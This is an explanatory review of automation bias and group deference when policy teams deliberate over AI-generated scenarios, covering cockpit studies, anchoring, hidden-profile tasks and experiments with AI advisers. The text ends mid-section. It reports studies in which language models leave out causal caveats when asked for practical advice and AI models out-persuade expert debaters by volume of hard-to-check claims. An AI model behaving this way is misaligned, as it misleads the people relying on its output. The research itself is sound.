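# Automation bias and deference when policy teams deliberate with AI-generated scenarios

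## What automation bias is, and what a team does with an AI-generated scenario

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it leaves out. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots in computerised cockpits, and others have since looked for it in medicine and the military. It now concerns policy work too, because planning teams, military staffs and foresight offices (which study possible futures for a government or organisation) have begun to discuss decisions using written scenarios, simulated crowds and wargame results generated by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

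One such team works at a university, where five people are mainly responsible for emergency planning and crisis communication. Every year they prepare for a graduation ceremony that fills a stadium. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) built them a simulation of the stadium's evacuation. It showed about 13,000 people as coloured dots, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated each person's actions after a severe weather announcement. The planners watched replays and compared the results of different procedures. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time it took 80% of the simulated crowd to get out by 23.0%, compared with the current procedure. Opening other exits saved almost no time, and neither did moving the volunteer coordinators, one of the planners' initial ideas. They sent the northwest exit to a formal feasibility review.

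Nobody in the room could know whether the 23% was right. The ceremony the researchers attended in May 2025 had passed without an emergency, so there was no real evacuation to compare the figure with. An outside observer couldn't tell from the decision whether the planners had weighed the result carefully or accepted it because it came from an impressive simulation.

### What the model decides

The replay is a shared artefact, meaning an output that every member of a group sees and discusses. The model determines much more of the content in some shared artefacts than in others.

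The AI model determines nearly everything in a written scenario. When someone asks how a port strike or a border incident could unfold over six months, the model supplies the events, their order and the causes that link them. Its omissions also determine what does not happen. People contribute the question and perhaps some background documents.

In an LLM agent simulation, the model makes many small choices. In the stadium simulation, GPT-4.1 chose where each person headed, whether they looked for relatives first, and what they wrote in a group chat. Ordinary program rules moved the simulated people and kept them from colliding, and the researchers copied the seats, aisles and exits from the real building. The simulation produced an evacuation time by running thousands of these choices through the floor plan, and GPT-4.1 never stated one itself. The cause of a wrong time would therefore be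 hard to trace.

In an AI-run wargame, people (or other models) play the sides and the model adjudicates, deciding what follows from the players' moves, such as whether a blockade holds or how an ally responds. A team can dispute a sentence in a written scenario by pointing to it, but to dispute a wargame ruling or the behaviour of a simulated crowd, the team needs some idea of what went into it.

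### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot reads an alert and doesn't check the instruments. This can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output although other available information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Complacency is a looser term for watching a system less closely than one should because it usually works, which can have no consequences for years until the system fails.

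The classic illustration of automation bias is a 1992 cockpit simulation of an engine fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with this checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine despite the evidence of their instruments, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The abstract of the original paper, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), gives no percentages. Its more guarded finding is that crews who rely on the checklist for the state of the aircraft, instead of on the aircraft's own indications, gather less information and may make dangerous errors.

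The 75% and 25% figures probably come from small samples. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) tested two electronic checklists and a paper one on twelve airline crews in a NASA simulator, and the 1992 paper compares the same three arrangements. If both papers draw on one experiment and the crews were evenly divided, the figures would be three crews out of four and one crew out of four. Samples that small are enough to show that the error happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

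Experiments from the late 1990s provide better counts. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator, following a target with a joystick, watching gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events the aid displayed a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six.

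The students who had the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Across all 100 events, they still averaged more correct responses than the students who worked without it, 88.67 against 83.68. The aid improved the average but created a new kind of mistake, which suggests how automation bias could persist in an organisation that looks only at its overall results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

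In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. In each pair, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, so these were hardly deliberating groups. Five planners who argue over a replay for an hour might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a second person is enough protection.

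Researchers disagree about why people make these errors. Some argue that people rely on the automated cue to save effort, and stop looking for evidence because the system appears to be doing it for them. Others argue that people overtrust the system and believe it is more capable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues use these two explanations to distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow an output without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the output anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence, and object that the strong form interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. The distinction matters to a planning team because presenting contrary evidence helps people who had not looked, but may do little for people who would discount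 it.

Errors of omission deserve more attention in policy work than the engine-fire story suggests. An earlier version of the stadium simulation included students and coordinators but no families. The planners found it credible and used its replays to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony. The researchers saw only when they watched the real event that more than half of those present were relatives and friends, and that the worst congestion formed near the family seats. Strictly, this counts as an error of omission only if the planners could have known where families gather, which they probably could if they prepare for the event every year.

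### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong advice that people follow. In Skitka's first experiment, participants followed wrong advice on average 3.92 times out of 6, or about 65%. Such a figure needs a comparison group, because some people would have made the same mistake unaided.

A switching rate is the share of people who at first disagreed with the advice and then adopted it. If the researcher knows which advice was right, the rate can show both overreliance (following an output when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", a form of underreliance in which people see a system err and then discount its advice even where the system outperforms human judgement.

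For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects the stadium to take 40 minutes to clear, then sees a simulated time of 28 minutes and revises her estimate to 31. She has moved 9 of the 12 minutes, so the weight she gave the simulation is (31 − 40) / (28 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the simulation, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its figure. Whether 0.75 is appropriate depends on how accurate the simulation and her own estimates have been. If simulated times had usually been closer to real ones than her estimates were, she should have moved further.

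The formula also needs a first estimate. In a meeting that opens with the replay, the planner sees the 28 before she has thought of any number. Seeing it may still keep her final judgement close to 28, an effect psychologists call anchoring, but there is no first estimate from which to measure a shift.

Automation bias is harder to identify when the output is a scenario. Instruments can show immediately whether advice to shut down a particular engine is right, but a scenario about next year's ceremony usually has no correct answer at the time of use. It may never have one, because the emergency may not come, or may come after the team has changed its plans in response to the scenario. Agreement with a scenario therefore does not show bias by itself. Jovchevski and colleagues, following earlier work by Skitka on this point, count following a wrong output as automation bias only if evidence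 against it was available. They also exclude people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. By that definition, planners who accept the 23% in good faith, with no contrary evidence in reach, are not biased even if the northwest exit later turns out to be useless.

Scenarios may cause less automation bias than direct instructions do. Jovchevski and colleagues, who reviewed research on automated aids, note that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. A scenario is nominally analysis, but in practice it can come close to a recommendation. The university planners saw a graph of four procedures, one of which cleared the stadium markedly sooner than the others, and they could easily have read that as a recommendation.

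Even without a correct answer, an observer can record whether anyone looked for contrary evidence, which options the group dropped, and whether people mentioned things that only they knew. Psychologists study the last of these with a standard laboratory exercise called the hidden-profile task. The researcher gives everyone the facts that favour one option but scatters the facts that favour the best option among the members, so the group can find the best answer only by pooling what each person alone knows. In an invented version set at the stadium, everyone has seen the replay, which favours the northwest exit. Only the police liaison knows that ambulances would queue outside it, and only the facilities manager knows that the lane behind it floods in heavy rain. Either fact alone looks like a detail to sort out later, but together they point to another exit. The researcher can score a group's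 discussion because the problem was built to have a correct answer, which real planning problems do not come with.

### When deferring is a mistake

Deference means adopting an output because of its source, without judging its content. (Jovchevski and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for people who override contrary evidence they have seen.) Most deference is harmless. For example, people reasonably defer to weather forecasts and to the load limits posted on bridges. Deference is warranted when there is good reason to expect the source to do better than one's own judgement on the question at hand, and unwarranted when confidence in the source comes from something else, such as fluent prose or a good record on a different sort of question.

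A source can deserve deference on one question and not on another. Following the aid served Skitka's students well on most events, but badly on the six where it gave a wrong instruction and a gauge or map they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Three of the university planners had compared a simulated routine exit with their own experience of the ceremony and judged that the two matched. That match is a much stronger reason to trust the simulated crowd in a routine exit than in a bomb threat.

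The wording of an LLM's output doesn't help much in telling the cases apart. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) six short cases about the use of generative AI in organisations. Each case contained a correlation but too little evidence to claim a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 91.7% to 100% of each model's responses withheld the causal claim and explained why, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice about the same data. The models usually became cautious again when asked to reconsider the causal relationships, so they could produce the caveats but had left them out.

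Okumura studied only the outputs, and only in one subject area, so the experiment cannot show whether a reader would have noticed what was missing. Still, policy teams nearly always ask for the practical version, so they would be reading text that is worded just as confidently whether or not the evidence supports it. The direct test of how much such text changes a team's decision would be to give an AI-generated scenario to some policy teams at random and withhold it from others, but we know of no such trial.

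## Theory: why a shared output could mislead a group more than private advice

Without a trial of that kind, we must rely mostly on older research on judgement and groups for reasons to expect a shared scenario to affect a team differently from private advice. A planner who gets a bad answer from a chatbot at her desk brings one mistaken view to the meeting, where her four colleagues may hold other views. If the bad answer is on the screen when the meeting starts, all five begin from it. Several well-studied tendencies could then make the group's judgement worse than if its members had judged separately. A rival theory predicts that the group will do better, because people are good at finding faults in arguments that are not their own.

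### Anchoring, shared facts and responsibility

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

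A simulated evacuation time deserves more attention than a number from a wheel of fortune, so moving an estimate towards it may be sensible. But when a group shares one number, everyone's estimates move towards the same value. If five planners start from five different numbers, some will probably end up too high and others too low, and combining their estimates removes part of the error. If they all start from 28 minutes, their estimates will cluster around 28, and they may take their agreement as a sign that the figure is about right.

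Discussion also tends to return to what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explained this with their biased sampling model. People in a meeting mention only a sample of what they know, so a fact is more likely to come up when more of them know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 25% chance of mentioning it, a fact that five people know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), compared with 25% for a fact that one person knows. The model also includes a bias towards facts that support what members already prefer, because people recall those more easily and feel expected to argue for their own side.

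Stasser and Titus tested the model on students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and his rivals had four each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, so the members had his full profile only when they combined what they had read. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A, although the researchers had told everyone that other members might have different information. Discussion made little difference or made things worse. Where the partial profiles favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of students before the discussion to 75% after it.

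When a scenario is shown on a screen, everyone in the group sees all of it. In the invented stadium case, any of the planners can bring up the northwest exit, but only the police liaison can bring up the ambulances. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. The planners could therefore spend an hour on the details of a replay and gain little from it if they had no time left to discuss the ambulances. The scenario may also give people an early preference, which then affects what they remember and say.

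A shared output could also solve this problem. Groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment did best when everyone had read all the information. If someone tells the model about the ambulances and the lane that floods, and the scenario includes both, everyone who reads it will have facts that the group might never have pooled on its own.

People in a group can also each feel less responsible for acting, so that nobody acts. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from research in the 1960s, which found that bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. Checking a scenario is similar, because everyone benefits if somebody does it but nobody in particular has to. The evidence from automation research is mixed. Skitka's students who felt relieved of the monitoring made more errors, which fits the idea, but her pairs did no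 worse than people working alone. Diffusion may still have cancelled the benefit of having a second person check.

### Why a detailed scenario seems likely

People tend to judge a story by how well its parts fit together, and this can make a detailed scenario seem more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman described the error in 1983. It violates a simple rule of probability, which is that two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

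P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a possible cause more than tripled the estimate, although requiring a second event should have lowered it. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which forecasters put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

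Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so the invasion may have alerted one group to a way that relations could break down which the other had overlooked. In that case the scenario improved their judgement, and the other group's estimates were too low. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when people could compare the two statements directly. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the share making the error fell to 29%. The connection between age and heart attacks seems to have misled many of the students.

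Scenarios for policy teams usually contain several steps. If a scenario has six steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 26% (0.8⁶). A team that discusses the steps one by one will find each reasonable and may not notice how quickly the probability falls. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities this way favours outcomes that depend on a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible.

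Language models make this problem worse by making detail easier to add. Analysts used to have to write a richer scenario themselves, but a model adds names, dates and motives on request. Each added detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely to come true, and probably makes it easier to believe.

Vividness has a related effect, because people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. An expedition can seem extremely dangerous after someone describes everything that might go wrong, and safer than it is if the real dangers never come to mind. Similarly, a team that has spent a morning on one crisis may overestimate its likelihood and underestimate the likelihood of crises that nobody asked the model to write about.

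### Fluent text and the number of claims

An AI's writing may persuade people whatever the merits of its content. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI model or another person. The models ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

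Volume seems to explain most of the models' advantage. They normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to about 55 words per reply at a human typing speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

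A long written scenario also contains many specific claims, so a team could easily accept wrong ones along with right ones. But the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were very different from a planning meeting. The researchers measured changes in individual opinion, not how people use a scenario. They instructed the models to persuade and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A planning team knows that a model wrote its scenario and may read it more sceptically, although the researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

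The models' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. But a policy team that decides at the end of the meeting will have acted before the effect fades.

### A majority-vote model

A simple model shows why an error that everyone shares can do more damage than separate errors. The usual mathematical case for letting a group vote, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, is that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five planners vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with probability 0.7, and one planner's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three members are right. When each member is right with probability x, the chance of this is:

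M(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

The three terms give the chance that exactly three, exactly four and all five members are right. With x = 0.7, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for each member alone.

Now the planners see a shared output that is right with probability 0.8. Each independently adopts it with probability d and otherwise judges alone. When the output is right, a member can be right either by adopting it or by judging correctly, so x = d + 0.7(1 − d). When the output is wrong, only members who judge alone can be right, so x = 0.7(1 − d). The group's overall chance of being right is therefore:

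G(d) = 0.8 × M(d + 0.7(1 − d)) + 0.2 × M(0.7(1 − d))

At d = 0.5, for example, each member is right with probability 0.85 when the output is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The majority is right 97.34% of the time when the output is right and 23.52% of the time when it is wrong. Because the output is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 82.6% of the time overall.

| Chance that a member adopts the output (d) | Group right when the shared output is right | Group right when the shared output is wrong | Group right overall, one shared output | Group right overall, five separate outputs |
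|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 90.7% | 61.1% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 94.2% |

In the last column, each planner receives a private output that is right with probability 0.8, and errors are independent across the five outputs. Each planner is then right with probability 0.7(1 − d) + 0.8d, so more deference always helps.

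With a shared output, deference raises the group's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. When d is above a value just under 0.4, the group does worse than it would without the output. Each planner still has good reason to defer, because the output is right more often than she is. But the five planners voting independently are right more often than the output, and they lose that advantage when they all rely on it.

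The overall figures also mask a large change in which cases the group gets wrong. At d = 0.5, the group loses only about one point of accuracy on average, but when the output is wrong, the group is now wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Without the output, it would have got about one in six of those cases wrong.

Private advice is less likely to mislead a group than a shared output only because its errors are independent. Five planners who each ask the same model the same question would probably get similar errors, so they would be close to sharing one output without knowing it.

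Other assumptions favour the planners. If they trained together or read the same briefing, their mistakes will overlap and 83.7% is too high. If all five always agreed, they would be right 70% of the time and would gain from deferring completely to the output. Deferring completely would also be better than ignoring the output if it were right 90% of the time.

The model's most important assumption is that people adopt the output as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. If they adopted it with probability 0.5 when it was right and 0.2 when it was wrong, the group would be right 90.1% of the time. Even a moderate ability to tell good outputs from bad ones would therefore make a shared output worth having. The model doesn't include discussion, which might give a group that ability or take it away.

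### Why discussion might expose a bad output

The argumentative theory of reasoning, which Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in 2011, gives reason to expect that a group can catch bad scenarios that a single reader would miss. According to the summary in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), people reason mainly to persuade others and to avoid being misled by them. They look mostly for support when they argue for their own beliefs, and are more critical of other people's arguments. Psychologists call this critical attitude epistemic vigilance. The bias is useful in a group whose members disagree but want the right answer, because each person builds a case for one view and the others look for its faults.

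Discussion also lets one person change the result, which a silent vote does not. Suppose a scenario is wrong and each of five planners has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw that the others would recognise once they heard about it. At least one planner will notice it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If the group votes without talking and needs three people to have noticed, it will be right only 32% of the time. A real meeting will be closer to the first figure when the flaw is easy to demonstrate. It is easier for a planner to show her colleagues that a lane floods than to show that a scenario is wrong about how an ally would respond in four months' time.

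Disagreement alone may not be enough, either. Stasser and Titus divided some of their groups between candidates B and C, expecting the conflict to bring out more information. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups that leaned towards B, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who favoured him from the start. Someone may need to argue for the neglected option, and a group can assign that job. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more emotional conflict.

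De Jong and colleagues doubt that people are as vigilant towards a language model as towards each other. They argue that a model's apparent authority can discourage scrutiny, and that consulting it too early can leave everyone with similar ideas and little to argue about. They therefore propose that people develop their own positions first, but this is not an experimental result. It is also unclear from the theory how people will treat a text that nobody in the room wrote. They may criticise it freely because no colleague will take offence, or let it pass because nobody is arguing for it.

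Groups may also resist outside advice because working together makes people more confident. Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller showed this with pairs in *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012). As the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* recounts, 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or with a partner. They then saw other participants' estimates and could revise their own. Individuals gave the outside estimates a weight of about 0.32, and pairs about 0.20. The pairs' greater confidence statistically explained the difference. Pairs' initial estimates were marginally more accurate than individuals', but pairs lost that lead after the revisions because they used the advice less.

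Critics questioned whether the pairs had made a mistake, arguing that a pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so one more opinion deserves a third of the weight rather than half. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that two people who talk before they estimate do not contribute two independent opinions. The pairs' estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the simple average of two people's separate estimates.

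The critics then repeated the experiment in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019), testing 303 pairs and 194 individuals across three studies. In the first study, pairs again gave advice less weight than individuals did (0.23 compared with 0.36). Pairs discounted advice both on questions where people's errors tend to cancel out and on questions where nearly everyone errs in the same direction and a partner's opinion therefore adds very little. People seem to know that a second opinion helps, but they don't seem to notice when both people have made the same mistake.

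All these pairs had agreed on an estimate before they saw any advice. A team that opens its meeting with a scenario has no estimate of its own to defend, and it may form its joint view around the scenario. Its extra confidence could then lead it to discount later information, such as a warning from the fire service about the northwest exit. Collaboration might therefore make a team too attached to an AI output it sees early, as well as too dismissive of one that comes late.

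### Predictions that evidence could decide

The predictions of these theories differ most clearly when outputs are wrong. If sharing an output is harmful in itself, groups that see the same wrong output should follow wrong advice more often than groups whose members receive separate outputs with different mistakes, even when the outputs are equally accurate on average. If people are good at checking each other's arguments, some members who accepted a wrong output in private should reject it during the discussion. Testing this requires recording what each member thought before the discussion.

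Researchers also need to include outputs that are right. A group that has learned to tell right outputs from wrong ones will rely less on the wrong ones after discussion and at least as much on the right ones, while a group that is merely overconfident, like Minson and Mueller's pairs, will discount both. Showing the output to some groups at the start and to others only after they have reached a view would test the effect of confidence more directly. The groups that see it first should follow it more closely and be slower to accept later evidence against it.

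A meeting transcript could show whether the output keeps members from sharing what they know individually. The biased sampling model predicts that members will mention fewer facts that only they hold when a scenario is in front of them, unless the scenario contains those facts. The argumentative theory predicts that members will raise more objections and change their minds more often in response to them.

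Researchers can test whether added detail makes a scenario seem more likely, even when nobody knows the outcome. They could give some teams a short scenario and others the same scenario with several extra events, and ask each team how likely its version is. The longer version can't be more probable than the shorter one, so a higher average estimate for it would be a mistake whatever happens later.

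## Laboratory experiments on groups that receive AI advice

Four experiments from 2023 to 2026 are relevant to these predictions. Only one compares groups with individuals who received the same AI advice. The others concern what teams do with facts that only the AI has, how an AI's manner affects a discussion, and how people respond when several AIs agree.

### Groups and individuals with the same advice

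For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer. For each case, everyone saw eight facts about the defendant, such as age and previous crimes, and only a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that many American states have used. COMPAS is much simpler than a language model. Participants first practised on eight cases and learned the outcome of each, so they knew that COMPAS had got five right. They then judged six more cases, with a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer.

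Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong:

| | Individuals | Groups | Three individuals voting (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% | 69% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | 54% |
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% | 65% |

The last column is a calculation, not an experimental result. Majority voting alone can make a group side with the AI more often than its members do. If three people each follow the AI independently with probability p, a majority follows it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 54% when p = 0.53. Some cases were surely easier than others, but even the mixture of cases most favourable to this explanation would raise the figure only to about 60%. Nearly half of the groups were pairs, and voting doesn't raise the rate for pairs who settle disagreements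 with a coin toss. The groups' rate of 68% therefore needs another explanation.

In the chat logs, some groups opened with COMPAS's prediction and spent the discussion deciding whether it was reasonable. Others used it to settle disagreements. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," wrote a member of one group. In another group, a participant thought the case could go either way and mentioned the machine's prediction. A second member disagreed with the prediction because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others came to agree. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when their members' opinions are weak and divided, and reject it when somebody has a strong opinion against it. They based this on reading the chats and did not test it.

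Following COMPAS more often made little difference to accuracy. Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups were 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, and COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the pool of cases the researchers drew from. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have scored about 72% and individuals about 61%.

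Discussion does not seem to have made the groups better at spotting bad advice. They followed correct predictions 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for individuals. This matters because, in the majority-vote model, a shared output helps a group most when its members can tell good outputs from bad ones.

Groups had some advantages. When they rejected a wrong prediction, their members were more confident in the correct answer (4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for individuals). Groups were also nearly as accurate about Black defendants (56.9%) as about white defendants (58.7%), while individuals were right about Black defendants only 48.4% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than about white defendants. On the other measures of fairness, groups and individuals did not differ reliably.

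Participants also divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart. Group members gave the AI 0.96 of an equal share of the credit for correct decisions, and individuals gave it 0.89. For wrong decisions, group members and individuals did not differ in how much they blamed themselves or the AI, relative to an equal share. This is weak evidence against diffusion of responsibility, because an equal share is a third of the blame in a group of three and half for someone working alone with the AI.

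Chiang and colleagues did not ask group members for a private answer after they had seen COMPAS's prediction and before they talked, so the experiment can't show how many people changed their minds during the discussion. It also had no groups that worked without the AI. In a pilot, people who judged the cases alone and without the AI were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and agreed with COMPAS on 42.3% of cases. People who find a task this hard have good reason to look for help, and groups on an easier task might have relied on the AI less.

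### Facts that only the AI holds

In the groups judging defendants, every member had the same information, so no one could improve a decision by contributing a fact the others lacked. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) used a hidden-profile task to study teams whose members each knew something different. They asked 215 German-speaking students, in 81 teams, to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good points and six bad ones. Every student knew the same 16 of these 40 facts, including all the rivals' good points and all of Gamma's bad ones. The researchers divided the other 24 facts into three sets of eight. Students had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to half an hour to talk face to face. Choosing Gamma earned each student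 a €3 bonus.

Some teams of three students had no AI. Other teams of three could use a laptop to question Alex, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that had all 40 facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third student and had the 16 common facts plus eight that neither of its two human partners knew. The students knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much. Alex recommended Gamma when it had all the facts. When it had only some of them, it recommended one of the wrong candidates, as the researchers intended.

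| | No AI | Alex with all the facts | Alex with partial facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Teams that accepted Alex's recommendation | – | 19 of 24 (79%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Share of the 24 uncommon facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |

(The acceptance figures leave out a few teams.)

Teams with the fully informed Alex often gave up the candidate they had favoured before the meeting. At least one student already knew each fact this Alex supplied and could confirm it. Nobody could confirm the eight facts that only the partly informed Alex had. Students working with it discussed those facts more than either student's own unique facts. They also asked Alex to repeat its information more often than the other teams did, and questioned its answers more. Most of these teams still chose a candidate that at least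 one of their students had preferred from the start. All eight teams that found Gamma included someone who had favoured Gamma before the discussion, much as in Stasser and Titus's experiment with student candidates.

These teams were right to be suspicious of Alex's recommendation, and more than half rejected it. But Alex's facts were correct, and rejecting the recommendation helped only if the team then combined those facts with its own. A policy team would have the same difficulty with an implausible scenario that contains a useful detail, because planners who dismiss the scenario may lose the detail as well.

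Zercher and colleagues think the students mistrusted Alex because they could not check information that only it had. Students rated their trust in the partly informed Alex at 3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the fully informed one. However, they gave these ratings after making their decision, and the partly informed Alex had recommended a poor candidate while the fully informed one had recommended the best. The lower trust could therefore be a reaction to bad advice. Separating the two explanations would require a partly informed Alex that recommended either Gamma or nobody.

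It is also unclear how much of the 41% reflects deference. Teams without an AI chose a wrong candidate 72% of the time, or about 24% for each of the three wrong candidates if their choices were spread evenly. By that rough comparison, Alex's bad recommendation swayed some teams, but the candidate it recommended may have looked best on the facts the students already had.

The 68% success rate came under favorable conditions. The researchers gave Alex every relevant fact and told it that all counted equally, so it only had to add up the good and bad points. A model asked about next year's ceremony has no complete list of facts and no agreed way to score the options.

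### Supportive and contrarian teammates

An AI can change a discussion through its manner as well as the information it provides. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people who joined online groups of three in August and September 2025. Each group had ten minutes to discuss one of three tasks by text: ranking the usefulness of salvaged items after a crash in a freezing wilderness, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AI agents. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers did not tell participants that any teammate might be an AI.

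The researchers instructed some agents to be supportive by encouraging people, agreeing with them and looking for consensus. They instructed others to be contrarian by questioning assumptions and raising objections. Afterwards, participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. They identified an AI teammate as an AI 31% of the time, and mistook a human teammate for an AI 28% of the time.

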